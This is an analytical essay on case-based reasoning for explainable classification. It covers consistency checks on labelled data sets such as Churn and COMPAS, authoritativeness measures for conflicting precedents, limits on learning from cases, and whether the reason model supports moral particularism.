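Such justifications may also be too long. The one printed for the poisonous mushroom compares two mushrooms on 21 features, most of which are the same for both, and Prakken and Ratsma themselves conclude that users need to see fewer.

A useful experiment would give people correct and incorrect outputs, some with a justification and some without, and measure how often they accept each kind. If justifications led people to accept more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones, the reply about assumptions would hold in practice. If they raised acceptance of both equally, AF-CBA would make classifiers more persuasive without helping users catch mistakes.

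## Checking labelled data for consistency and reasoning from conflicting cases

Citing a past case does little to support an output if other past cases force the opposite outcome. But such a contradiction is useful to anyone who maintains the data, because it identifies two labels that are inconsistent with each other. The a fortiori constraint can therefore be used to check labels without a classifier or an argument game.

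### Comparing cases with opposite labels

A case with facts X and outcome s conflicts with a case with facts Y and the opposite outcome, t, if Y is at least as strong for s as X on every dimension. The first case then received s even though its facts support s no more strongly than the second's. X is also at least as strong for t as Y. Since every conflict involves one case with each label, a program only has to compare cases with opposite labels. For the 7,032 telecom customers in the Churn data, 27% of whom left, this means about ten million pairs, which is little work for a computer.

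Suppose a bank has records of four loan applicants. A higher income and more years in the same job favour granting the loan, and higher debts favour refusing it.

| | Income | Debts | Years in job | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40,000 | 5,000 | 4 | refused |
| Ben | 35,000 | 8,000 | 2 | granted |
| Cleo | 30,000 | 2,000 | 6 | granted |
| Dov | 30,000 | 9,000 | 1 | refused |

There are four pairs to check. The bank refused Ana a loan and granted Ben one, even though she earns more, owes less and has been in her job longer, so their cases conflict. Ana's case does not conflict with Cleo's, because Ana owes more than Cleo and has spent less time in her job. Dov is weaker than Ben on all three dimensions, and weaker than Cleo on two and equal to her on the third, so his refusal is consistent with both of their loans.

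No two rows here are the same, so a search for identical applicants with different labels would find nothing. Identical rows with opposite labels always conflict, but Peters and colleagues point out that inconsistency in a case base also covers other conflicts and is therefore more common. Detecting these other conflicts requires directions. The approach of Čyras and colleagues does not use directions, so it can recognise a contradiction only between cases with exactly the same features.

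Two measures summarise the conflicts in a whole data set. The first is the share of consistent cases, meaning those without any conflict, which is 50% here. The second is the smallest share of cases that must be removed to end all conflicts, which is 25% here because removing either Ana's or Ben's case is enough. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the bank had granted Ben's loan when he earned 10,000, owed 20,000 and had only just started his job. His case would then conflict with Dov's as well as Ana's, leaving only Cleo's consistent. The share of consistent cases would fall to 25%, but removing Ben's case alone would still end all conflicts.

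### How consistent real data sets are

In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma report both figures for their three data sets.

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent cases, 500-case samples | 98.60% | 84.20% | 79.80% |
| Consistent cases, full size | 98.82% | 48.38% | 79.80% |
| Removals needed, 500-case samples | 0.20% | 5.60% | 3.20% |
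| Removals needed, full size | 0.32% | 11.35% | 3.20% |

More than half of the customers in the full Churn data conflict with at least one other customer, but removing about one in nine of them eliminates all the conflicts. A fairly small number of exceptional customers, like Ben in the second version of the loan example, cause most of the conflicts.

The Churn percentages also depend heavily on the size of the data set. Adding a case can create conflicts but never resolves one, so a customer who is consistent with 500 others may not be consistent with 7,000. These percentages therefore can't show that one bank labels more carefully than another if their data sets differ greatly in size.

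Prakken and Ratsma find the differences between the data sets unsurprising, because mushrooms reflect biological facts, admissions officers at similar institutions probably share some values, and telecom customers want different things. This explanation is plausible in general, but these data are weak evidence for it. Van Woerkom and three co-authors, who repeated the test in 2024, note that all three data sets seem to be largely synthetic. The telecom company is fictional and the mushrooms are hypothetical samples. The creator of the Admission data described entering values by hand at random, so shared values among admissions officers can hardly explain the consistency of those data.

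Peters and colleagues tested six data sets, taking samples of the larger ones.

| Data set | What the label records | Cases | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | whether an online payment was fraudulent | 6,000 | 0% |
| Admission | whether an applicant got a place | 500 | 3.20% |
| Churn | whether a customer left | 7,032 | 8.43% |
| No-shows | whether a patient missed an appointment | 6,000 | 14.90% |
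| SCOTUS | how the US Supreme Court decided | 6,000 | 16.83% |
| COMPAS | whether an offender reoffended | 6,000 | 21.13% |

The last column is labelled the percentage of inconsistent cases, but its figures are the smallest number of removals divided by the number of cases. They can therefore be compared with Prakken and Ratsma's removals, but not with Prakken and Ratsma's shares of consistent cases.

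Both teams had to remove 16 cases from Admission. For Churn, one paper reports 798 removals and the other 593 for the same number of customers, and neither explains why. The two teams must have prepared the Churn features differently, because the average number of best precedents, which does not depend on removals, also differs (77 and 34). For Admission, this average is 106 in both papers. The removal procedure may also contribute to the difference in removals, since Prakken and Ratsma write of removing the "most inconsistent" cases, which may remove more than necessary.

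The way Peters and colleagues coded the categories is a more likely cause of the smaller number of conflicts than their decision to leave out features they considered unimportant. Any two customers can be compared on payment method when it is one ranked dimension, but splitting it into several yes-or-no features makes many of them incomparable, so conflicts disappear. Leaving out features can only increase conflicts, because with fewer features to compare, one customer is more often at least as strong as another on all of them.

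Van Woerkom and his co-authors obtained yet another figure for Churn, with 59.2% of cases consistent instead of 48.38%. They attribute the difference to duplicate rows, which they deleted, but their data set is only 22 rows smaller, and that cannot shift the figure by eleven percentage points. Anyone who reports a consistency figure should therefore publish how they coded and ordered the features.

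### Landmark cases and the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial program used across the United States to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica published data on people the program had assessed in Broward County, Florida, including whether they reoffended within two years. Van Woerkom and his co-authors compared 5,873 of these people by age, sex, seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and number of prior offences, and found that only 8.1% of the cases were consistent.

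To find the cause, the researchers looked for *landmark cases*. A landmark is a case whose outcome is not forced by any other case in the case base. All other cases are redundant as precedents, because any outcome they force is also forced by some landmark. The 5,873 cases include only 88 landmarks, so a person has far fewer cases to inspect.

About three-quarters of the 5,400 inconsistent people conflict with one of two landmarks. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who faced a felony charge and spent 70 days in jail, but did not reoffend. His case conflicts with 1,765 people who did. The other is a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who faced a minor charge and spent no time in jail, but did reoffend. Her case conflicts with 2,296 people who did not. These two cases show how strongly a few exceptions can affect the share of consistent cases, but removing them would not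 make the data consistent. In Peters and colleagues' version of the data, that required removing a minimum of about a fifth of the cases.

The researchers then simplified the data to age and number of prior offences, and replaced the true outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for everyone aged 18 to 20, for those aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The relabelled data were 100% consistent, with six landmarks among 907 cases. With the true outcomes, only 4.2% of the simplified cases were consistent.

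### Why two cases may conflict

The conflict between Ana and Ben could have several explanations:

- A clerk entered one of the outcomes wrongly.
- The bank treated Ana unfairly, or did Ben a favour.
- The bank knew something that the records omit, such as an earlier default by Ana.
- One of the directions is wrong, at least for applicants like these.
- The outcome depends partly on chance. This would be an odd excuse for a loan decision but an ordinary one if the label recorded whether the borrower repaid.

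The test alone cannot determine which of these is true, or which of the two labels to correct. Other research on COMPAS shows that the first impression can be misleading.

The developers of COMPAS have indicated that its risk scores for defendants come largely from regression models. Such models add up weighted features, so a defendant who is at least as risky as another on every feature should get at least as high a score. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, checked this for about 11,700 assessments, using personal details and criminal records collected by ProPublica. At most 14% of the cases were consistent, and often almost none were, whichever score they used and however they set the features' directions.

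They conclude that the data probably lack features that the program uses. In their example, a woman of 30 with one prior offence gets a score of 5. A woman of 25 with two should then score at least 5, so a score of 4 looks like a mistake. But if the program also measures drug problems, and the older woman's is severe while the younger woman's is mild, then the younger woman is less risky in one respect and the scores no longer conflict. COMPAS does use a drug scale, which ProPublica's data do not contain.

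The test also uncovered an error in the data. COMPAS recommends a level of supervision for each person, based mainly on the risk scores. Van Woerkom and colleagues found that 84% of these recommendations were consistent with the raw scores, and 100% were consistent with the same scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Consistency should not rise on the coarser scale, because converting the scores can make two people equal but should never reverse their order, so it can only add conflicts.

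The researchers investigated and found a man with a raw score of 0.14 in the seventh decile and another with a lower raw score, 0.11, in the eighth. For the general reoffending score, only 23% of the conversions were consistent. The researchers do not know the cause, but as far as they know, nobody had noticed the error in the years since ProPublica published the data. This is the best evidence so far that the test is useful in practice, though people who understood the scores had to work out what the conflicts meant.

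### Directions taken from the same labels

As in the lamp example, correct labels can conflict when a feature has no fixed direction. Van Woerkom and his co-authors tested 99,988 invented applications for a benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. A fixed rule generated every label, so none was wrong. But distance from the hospital counts in favour of the benefit for out-patients and against it for in-patients. Only 71.1% of the cases were consistent when the directions came from correlations, and 48.5% when they came from logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of all the features together. After the researchers removed the features without a fixed direction and adjusted the rule to match, every case was consistent.

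On the Churn data, by contrast, logistic regression raised the share of consistent cases from 59.2% to 95.6%. The number of landmarks also rose, from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010, which means that six in seven customers have an outcome that no other customer's case forces. The researchers see the higher consistency as a sign that logistic regression is the better method. It may be, but there are also far fewer comparisons in which a conflict could appear. One possible reason for this is that long-standing customers have usually also paid more in total. If the regression counts long standing as a sign of staying and a high total as a sign of leaving, hardly any two customers are comparable.

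A designer who ranks no values at all can find conflicts only between identical rows. High consistency is therefore reassuring only if many cases could have conflicted.

Estimating directions from the labels is also circular, because the labels then help set the standard used to test them. Suppose the bank has discriminated against women for years, and its records include each applicant's sex. Being a man correlates with getting a loan, so the program counts it in an applicant's favour. Ana is now weaker than Ben on one dimension, and the test no longer detects a conflict between their cases because it treats their sex as a legitimate difference.

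Estimating the directions from one half of the data and testing the other half would help only against accidental patterns, since the same bias affects both halves. An auditor looking for unfair decisions should instead take directions from people who can defend them, and leave out any feature that ought to make no difference. Even then, a bank that refused every woman, and every man with the same finances, would pass the test, because decisions can be consistent and still wrong.

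### Judgements and events

Whether a conflict calls for correction depends on what the label records. A *normative* label, such as a loan decision, records somebody's judgement about what to do or how to classify a case. If the bank refuses Ana a loan and grants Ben one, Ana can reasonably ask for an explanation. Other labels record events, such as a customer leaving. If one customer leaves and another with more reason to leave stays, neither has made a mistake, and there is no label to correct.

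Van Woerkom and his co-authors interpret their results on reoffending by distinguishing outcomes from judgements. If an older woman with no record reoffends, that does not set a precedent for anyone else. But someone who judges her to be at high risk should be willing to say the same about people who are at least as risky. The relabelled data fit this interpretation, since a single rule produced all the judgements, though a different rule, like the one for hospital visits, might have produced conflicts.

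The figures from Peters and colleagues suggest that the kind of label only partly explains how consistent a dataset is. Supreme Court decisions are judgements by people who take precedent seriously, yet making those data consistent required removing twice as large a share of cases as Churn did. A table of features probably leaves out much of what mattered to the justices. The Fraud labels record events and contain no conflicts, but if fraudulent payments were rare in the sample, few pairs could have conflicted.

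### Letting old conflicts stand

Deleting cases can restore consistency, but it has drawbacks. Removing either Ana or Ben would work, and minimizing the number of deletions gives no reason to prefer one. Deleting as few cases as possible also tends to remove exceptional ones, which may be the cases someone considered most carefully. And where people taught the norms, deleting a case overrules one of them without saying so. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2022), in *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness*, describe deletion as possible but undesirable.

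The ordinary reason model cannot be applied directly to a case base that still contains conflicts, because it permits only decisions that leave the case base consistent, and no new decision can do that. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision be permitted as long as it adds no *new* conflict between reasons. For a consistent case base, this is the same as the original requirement.

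The childminder example can be adapted to have the same structure as hers. As before, the mother let the girl out when a friend was waiting, the girl's homework was done and it was raining, and she gave the friend as her reason. Now suppose that when a friend was waiting, it was raining and it was late, the father kept the girl in because of the rain, and the robot did not check his answer. The mother has ranked the friend above the rain, and the father has done the opposite.

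| New evening | What the parents' decisions allow |
|---|---|
| Friend; rain | Either outcome |
| Friend, homework; rain | Only going out |
| Friend; rain, late | Only staying in |
| Friend, homework; rain, late | Either outcome, but not because of the friend alone or the rain alone |

On the first of these evenings, either decision would only repeat a ranking that one parent has already made, so the conflict gets no worse. The second evening has the same facts as the mother's. Keeping the girl in because of the rain would rank the rain above the friend and the homework together. That would contradict the mother's decision, and the father never made that ranking, so her decision still settles the evening. For the same reason, his decision still settles evenings like his own. The disagreement leaves open only the question they disagree about.

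Canavotto also gives a quick way to check a proposed decision. Suppose someone wants to decide Y for s and cites the reason Q. An opposing precedent (X, R, t) is a *defeater* if Q ⊆ X(s) and R ⊆ Y(t), which is the conflict the childminder checks for. A precedent (X, R, s) on the same side is a *supporter* if R ⊆ Q and Y(t) ⊆ X(t). The decision is allowed if it has no defeater or has at least one supporter.

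A supporter is enough because its ranking already places Q above everything in Y(t), so the new decision adds nothing to the priority order. This shortcut needs at most one comparison for each opposing precedent and two for each precedent on the same side. Without it, a program would have to examine every pair of opposing reasons, about 67 million pairs for the 26 factors in CATO.

The quick test for forced outcomes therefore needs only a small change. An outcome is obligatory if some precedent passes the test for it and none passes the test for the opposite outcome. If precedents pass for both outcomes, or for neither, the decision-maker may choose either. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permitted and that contradictory obligations never arise, however inconsistent the case base is.

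The weakness of this approach is that it ignores how many supporters and defeaters there are. One supporter outweighs any number of defeaters, so a single careless answer from a babysitter can reopen a question that the parents have settled the same way many times. The approach would be of little use for the data on reoffending. If we apply the same idea to the result model, a situation is open whenever precedents force both outcomes, which is true of 92% of the people in those data.

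### Counting support

Peters and colleagues handle conflicting cases with *authoritativeness*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the rest of the case base supports citing a precedent. They want to claim that similar cases usually, rather than always, get a certain outcome.

For a precedent c, consider all the cases that are at least as strong for its outcome as c is. Let nₐ be the number of them that got the same outcome, including c itself, and n_d the number that got the opposite one. If N is the size of the case base, the four versions are:

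- relative: r = nₐ / (nₐ + n_d)
- absolute: a = nₐ / N
- product: r × a
- harmonic: (1 + β²) × r × a / (β² × r + a)

The parameter β sets the relative importance of r and a. The best results came with β = 1, which gives them equal importance and reduces the harmonic version to 2ra / (r + a). Three invented precedents in a case base of 1,000 show how the versions differ.

| | nₐ | n_d | Relative | Absolute | Product | Harmonic |
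|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Q | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.030 | 0.0225 | 0.0577 |
| R | 31 | 31 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.0155 | 0.0584 |

The relative version ranks P first, although only P itself supports it. The product ranks Q first, which seems the most sensible choice. The absolute and harmonic versions rank R first, although half of the relevant cases contradict it. In a large case base, a is usually much smaller than r, which makes the harmonic version close to 2a, so contradictions hardly affect it.

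AF-CBA uses authoritativeness when it selects best precedents. To measure the effect, Peters and colleagues counted *inconsistent forcings*. They took each case in turn as the focus case, counted the best precedents that forced the opposite of its outcome, and added up the counts.

| | Without authoritativeness | Relative | Absolute | Product | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 496 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
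| Churn | 19,484 | 6 | 42 | 4 | 4 |
| SCOTUS | 62,600 | 52 | 262 | 16 | 16 |
| No-shows | 333,584 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| COMPAS | 492,176 | 0 | 256 | 0 | 0 |

Fraud had none to begin with. The drawback of the relative version is that it raises the average number of best precedents for SCOTUS from 29 to 345, whereas the harmonic version raises it only to 44. Peters and colleagues recommend the harmonic version but note that it differs little from the product.

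The published definitions do not fully explain why the count for COMPAS falls from 492,176 to 0. Under the new definition, a precedent stops being best only if another one has fewer relevant differences and is at least as authoritative. A precedent with no relevant differences therefore always remains best, however little support it has. For the count to reach zero, the experiment must also have prevented poorly supported precedents from forcing an outcome, which fits the paper's informal description of the idea. The labels have not changed, so the contradictions are still in the data even though the method no longer counts them, and a user may want to know about them.

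It is also doubtful that these numbers measure authority. The woman of 49 who reoffended is one of the two most disruptive cases in Van Woerkom's version of the COMPAS data. Almost everyone else who reoffended was at least as likely to do so as she was, so nₐ is 2,700, while n_d is 2,296. Her relative authoritativeness is only 0.54, but her harmonic score is about 0.50. If an imaginary young man with many prior offences reoffended, and only 40 people were at least as risky as he was, 36 of whom reoffended, his relative score would be 0.90 but his harmonic score would be about 0.01. The harmonic score gives her surprising case far more authority than his typical one because more people are at least as risky as she is.

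### Norms from several teachers

When cases record events, counting is a reasonable way to handle conflicts between them. If nine out of ten similar customers left, the tenth is an exception, and the prediction should be that another such customer will leave. The relative version estimates this proportion, but it needs enough cases to be reliable.

When several people teach the norms, it is less clear what the number of answers on each side measures. A babysitter who is there every afternoon may answer forty questions while a parent answers four, and the babysitter's view would prevail because she was at home more often. Counting people instead of answers would avoid this, but would still give her the same vote as a parent.

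Because the childminder does not store forced decisions, a question that everyone considers settled may appear in the case base only once. Disputed questions recur with small variations and collect many precedents. A norm with few precedents could therefore be so clear that nobody needed to repeat it.

Learning how reliable each precedent is, as Morello and colleagues do, would not solve this problem, because in a household the data would be the family's other decisions. A precedent would count as reliable if it agreed with those decisions, so if a grandmother was right about something the others had overlooked, her decision would get a low reliability score.

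An alternative to counting is to rank the decision-makers, as a household could do with parents and babysitters. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) argue that a model of precedent should take into account the hierarchy of courts and when each decision was made. Peters and colleagues likewise suggest that a supreme court's decisions could rank above those of lower courts.

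If the mother and father have equal authority and have made one decision each, the robot can't resolve their disagreement by rank or by majority. Canavotto's rule at least shows that they disagree about whether a waiting friend matters more than rain. The robot could show the parents both decisions and ask them to settle that question together. Until they do, it has no good reason to prefer either parent's answer.

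## How much can be learned from cases without rules

A robot can be left without an answer even when the people it learns from don't contradict each other. In the original childminder example, the adults' three decisions were consistent but settled only 22 of 64 situations. How many situations a decision settles depends on what the robot stores about it.

### What a single precedent settles

Suppose four factors favour outcome s and four favour t. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁸ = 256 situations. In one of them, three factors for s and two for t are present, and somebody decides for s.

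If the robot stores only the outcome, this precedent forces s wherever the same three favourable factors are present and there is no opposing factor beyond the same two. The fourth favourable factor and the two opposing factors can each be present or absent, so the precedent settles 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, including its own.

Suppose the decision-maker cited one of the three favourable factors as sufficient. Only that factor has to be present, and the other three can vary in 2³ = 8 ways. The opposing factors can still vary in four ways, so the precedent settles 8 × 4 = 32 situations.

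| What the robot stores | Situations settled |
|---|---|
| Facts and outcome, without directions | 1 |
| Facts and outcome, with directions | 8 |
| The same, with a reason that cites two factors | 16 |
| The same, with a reason that cites one factor | 32 |

In general, if m factors in total favour the winning side, the reason includes r of them, and q opposing factors were present, the precedent settles 2^(m − r + q) situations. The number doubles with each favourable factor left out of the reason and each opposing factor present. Very little can therefore be learned from easy cases. A win based on all four favourable factors with no opposing factors settles only its own situation, whereas a win based on one favourable factor against all four opposing factors settles 128 situations, half of the total.

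A label alone thus gives less information than a label with a reason, in this example a quarter as much. Ordinary training data contain only labels, so they support the result model and nothing stronger. To learn more from its records, a bank would have to ask its loan officers which reasons decided each case, preferably soon after the decision.

There is some evidence that reasons also matter in real courts. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a precedent influences later cases mainly through its facts, as Goodhart held, or mainly through its arguments, as Lord Halsbury held. In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the arguments of the cited precedents were more informative about later outcomes than the facts were. For some provisions the facts were more informative, and the paper presents some evidence that these provisions involve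 less straightforward legal concepts. A judge's written argument contains much more than a list of factors, so this result supports the general idea but not the particular numbers above.

Reasons also have a drawback, since people may agree on a decision but disagree about why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains his view that such agreements let people with different values live under the same law, because they only have to agree about particular cases. Suppose both parents want to let the girl out, the mother because a friend is waiting and the father because the homework is done. The robot can store the two factors together as the reason. Each parent thinks one of the factors is enough, so each must accept that the two together are enough. In the counting example, this compromise would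 settle 16 situations, half as many as a single agreed factor would and twice as many as a bare label would.

### Where all monotone classifications agree

A *classification* assigns s or t to every situation. As before, it is *monotone* if a change in the winner's favour never reverses the outcome. Usually many monotone classifications fit the same case base. An outcome is forced exactly when all of them agree on it.

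To see why, suppose first that a precedent forces s in some situation. That situation is at least as strong for s as the precedent, so any monotone classification that gives the precedent s must also give s here. (If the precedent has a stated reason, the classification must fit the reduced situation described earlier, which leaves out the winner's other factors.)

Now suppose that no precedent forces s in this situation. One classification gives s wherever a precedent forces it and t everywhere else. It is monotone, because a precedent that forces s still forces it when the case for s gets stronger. It gives every precedent its actual outcome, because the case base is consistent. Since it gives t in this situation, the fitting classifications do not all agree on s.

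Learning theorists call the set of all classifications that fit the examples the *version space*. Most learning programs, including those that learn weights or rules, choose one member of this set and apply it to every case. A robot that follows the reason model acts alone only when all the classifications in the version space give the same outcome. Liu and colleagues use a similar classifier to prove that every consistent case base has a classifier that fits it. Their classifier gives the outcome when the case base forces one and a question mark otherwise.

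If the teacher's view is monotone and she applies it without mistakes, it is one of the classifications in the version space, so a forced outcome can never contradict what she would have decided.

Learners that go further lose this guarantee. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a lower court learns from a high court's rulings, and a litigator chooses which cases the high court hears. The high court would find for the plaintiff in almost every situation. The litigator wants plaintiffs to lose everywhere, so she brings one of the few cases that the high court decides against the plaintiff, and loses it. The lower court copies the nearest precedent, and this is the only one it has, so it rules against plaintiffs everywhere. It now disagrees with the high court in almost every situation, even though the ruling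 it learned from was correct.

Under the a fortiori constraint, the same ruling would settle only situations at least as strong for the defendant, and a high court with monotone views would agree with the outcome in all of them. The litigator could still influence which of the court's views became binding, but she could not use one ruling to extend an outcome to situations where the court would reject it.

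### The limit on what cases can teach

The drawback of this guarantee is the number of decisions needed to settle every situation. With the same eight factors, a situation gets one point for each factor for s that is present and one for each factor for t that is absent. One situation is at least as strong for s as another exactly when it has every point the other has.

There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 situations with exactly four of the eight points, and none has all the points of another. A teacher can label these 70 in any way she likes, and the result is still monotone if we give s to every situation with five or more points and t to every situation with three or fewer. So even after hearing 69 of her verdicts, the robot cannot infer the seventieth.

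Eight factors may therefore require up to 70 independent verdicts. A theorem Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 implies that no larger set of situations has verdicts that are all independent. The maximum is 184,756 with twenty factors and 10,400,600 with the 26 factors in CATO, far more than the trade secrets cases courts will ever decide.

Even a simple policy can take many cases to teach this way. Suppose the teacher decides for s whenever more factors favour s than t, and for t otherwise. The two sides are tied in 70 situations, and s leads by one factor in 56. Changing the outcome in any one of these 126 situations would leave the classification monotone, so the robot can be certain of the teacher's policy only after it has learned all 126 outcomes. Stated reasons do not reduce this number, because every factor on the winning side is needed in such close situations, and a reason given in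 an easier case can replace only one of the 126 outcomes.

Another teacher decides for s whenever a parent has promised and ignores everything else. Two labels are enough to teach her policy. One is s for a situation where the promise is the only favourable factor and all four opposing factors are present. The other is t for a situation with the other three favourable factors and no opposing ones. Each label settles 128 situations. Both teachers can state their policies in one sentence, so a short policy is not necessarily easy to teach by precedent. The difficulty depends on how many situations are borderline, meaning that any single change against the winning side would reverse the outcome.

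A *teaching dimension* is the smallest number of examples that leaves only one possible answer. It is 126 for the teacher who counts factors and 2 for the one who cares only about promises, but these figures are for a learner that assumes only monotonicity. A learner that also assumed equal weights would only need to find out how the first teacher handles ties. Dutz and colleagues cite a proof that a teacher who can invent any cases she likes needs only two to teach any linear boundary to a support vector machine, a program that draws the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side.

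Real teachers seldom have that freedom, and this is where stated reasons help most. Suppose the promise-minded teacher decides a situation with all four favourable factors and two opposing ones. Her label alone settles 4 situations. If she adds "because of the promise", it settles 32, because the decision now also covers situations that lack the other three favourable factors. It still doesn't cover situations with opposing factors that were absent from the original. If she added that she would have decided the same way whatever counted against it, the number would quadruple. But that remark sounds very much like a rule, and the reason model does not store such remarks.

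### Why real domains may be easier

The worst case assumes that every combination of factors comes up. Tao (2025), in *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, studies how many labels a learner needs for the items it actually has. One application is matching Amazon and eBay advertisements for the same product, where a person can check any pair but checking every pair would be too expensive.

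The number of labels needed depends on the *width* of the set, which is the size of the largest group of items in which none is at least as strong as another. If n items have width w and some monotone classifier fits all their labels, a number of labels proportional to w × log(n/w) is enough on average. This is roughly because the items can be arranged into w chains that each run from weakest to strongest. The outcome changes at most once along a chain, so a learner can find the change by repeatedly checking the middle item of the part that remains. In a chain of 1,000 loan applicants, about ten labels suffice. If applicants with higher incomes also tend to have lower debts and steadier jobs, the width may be small even though the bank records many features.

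Tao proves that when some labels are mistaken, finding the best monotone classifier can require a number of labels proportional to the size of the whole set, even in one dimension. A learner that accepts, on average, at most twice the smallest possible number of errors again needs only a multiple of w × log(n/w) labels. It can therefore still get a useful answer from a somewhat careless teacher, but without the guarantee it would have with correct labels.

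Decisions may also follow simpler patterns than monotonicity requires. In an experiment reported in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers trained a separate model for each judge in a group and found that small, readable formulas generally captured the judges' decisions. This is encouraging for a learner that looks for small formulas, but it does not help one that relies only on the a fortiori constraint, as the example of the teacher who counts factors shows. The judges also sometimes differed substantially from one another, so similar defendants were treated unequally. A learner that pooled their records would meet the conflicts described in the previous section.

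Canavotto and Horty's intermediate factors can reduce the number of independent labels in another way. Suppose the eight factors form two groups of four, each group bears on one intermediate question, and the answers to the two questions decide the case. Then at most 6 situations in each group and 2 combinations of answers can be labelled independently, a total of 14 compared with 70 without the groups. The teacher has to answer three questions about each case, and the reduction holds only if her judgements have this structure.

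None of this helps if informative cases never reach the teacher. *Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law* (Hartline, Linna and colleagues, 2022) models the common law as a learning algorithm. When going to court costs too much relative to the benefit, people bring too few cases, and inaccurate outcomes persist in the disputes they settle privately. If people have to bring their cases, or have enough incentive to, the inaccuracy disappears over time. The same failure could occur in a household if the parents find answering the robot a nuisance and switch it off on the evenings it could have learned from.

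### Does the model support moral particularism?

Moral particularism is the view that moral judgement needs no general principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), some particularists deny that there are any moral principles, while Dancy has at times defended the weaker claim that moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of them. The reason model seems to offer an argument for this weaker claim:

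1. The robot stores only particular cases.
2. Verdicts on new cases follow from the stored ones.
3. So the robot can judge new cases competently without general principles.

The model relies on more than cases, so this argument does not answer a common worry about particularism, that without principles nobody could apply what they learned from one case to the next.

Before the robot stores anything, its designers give it a list of factors and the direction in which each one counts. For example, the principle that a waiting friend counts in favour of going out applies to every evening, even ones nobody has considered. Philosophers call this a *contributory* principle because it covers what a feature contributes, not what to do overall. W. D. Ross defended such principles in 1930 while denying that any exceptionless principle determines our overall duty. The model fits Ross's position well.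 Dancy's position is more radical because he also doubts contributory principles.

There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, ways to assign two outcomes to 256 situations. Only about 5.6 × 10²² of them are monotone for a given set of directions, so the directions and the a fortiori constraint rule out nearly all the possibilities before the learner sees any cases.

The second step has a related problem, because a verdict on a new case follows from an old one only if we assume the a fortiori constraint. Without it, the precedent in the counting example would settle only 1 of 256 situations. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson 2016) explains that, on a particularist view, one cannot infer from a feature's importance in an imaginary case that it must have the same importance elsewhere. The constraint is awkward for a particularist to accept because it allows much the same inference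 from real cases.

A particularist could reply that the constraint is not substantive enough to count as a moral principle. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* notes that a principle should be substantive in some sense, and the constraint may only spell out what "at least as strong" means. This reply is plausible, but the particularist must then account for the directions, which determine which situations are stronger and are clearly substantive.

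A case generalizes further when the court states its reason. Liu and colleagues treat a reason together with its outcome as a *defeasible* rule, one that allows exceptions. The trade secrets case, c1, gives the rule that the plaintiff wins if the defendant deceived her. Later courts may add exceptions by distinguishing c1.

Liu and colleagues also show that each precedent yields a rule without exceptions. The rule from c1 is that the plaintiff wins if the defendant deceived her *and the product could not be reverse-engineered*. The added condition rules out the only factor for the defendant that was absent from c1. Similarly, the philosopher Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle takes over, given the facts. With a fixed list of factors, we can replace "that's it" with a list of the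 factors that must be absent.

Holton is still a kind of particularist, because he holds that no finite set of principles explains all the moral truths. With eight factors, a finite set is always enough, because there are only 256 situations to cover. So in this respect the disagreement is about whether the list of factors is ever complete. The parents who add the factor *aged ten or over* as their daughter grows up have some reason to agree with Holton.

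### What a particularist can reply

One reply is that the directions are not principles. Holism holds only that any reason *could* behave differently in some other case, so a waiting friend might still favour going out on every evening this family ever has. A direction would then be a convenient fact about one household, much as Dancy once suggested that "pain is bad" could be a reminder of how things have usually been. This may correctly describe what the designers believe, but the robot applies the direction every evening, even when the friend has chickenpox and nobody has listed chickenpox as a factor.

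A particularist can also reply that the machine needs a list of features only because it lacks judgement. The designers had to work out which features matter, and perhaps they did this by looking at particular cases. The philosopher John McDowell describes a virtuous person as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way", rather than one who applies universal principles. If he is right, the most important moral work is done before the model is applied, and the model cannot explain how people do it.

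Dancy suggested that neural networks could help to explain this ability, since they learn to classify cases without anyone giving them principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises doubts about his suggestion using simple networks that classify moral cases. It proposes that people who compare cases may rely on contributory standards that describe how cases are similar and are short and simple enough to survey. Systems such as Delphi make Dancy's suggestion more interesting now, because they take whole situations described in ordinary language. But such a network may have learned general patterns even if nobody has written them down, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it has.

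According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, argue that people can judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of features can serve as reasons and other features affect those reasons in regular ways. The reason model illustrates this argument because it works by assuming such a pattern. Some critics answer that moral skill can be wide-ranging and still fail in entirely new circumstances. The robot childminder has a modest skill of this sort, since it calls a parent when its precedents don't settle a case. But if the designers never listed the feature that makes an evening unusual, the robot will not detect that it should call.

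This does not refute the weaker form of particularism, since one machine's use of principles cannot prove that moral thought depends on them. The approach of Čyras and colleagues even works without directions, though it still needs a list of features and a default outcome. But the reason model does not demonstrate competence without principles.

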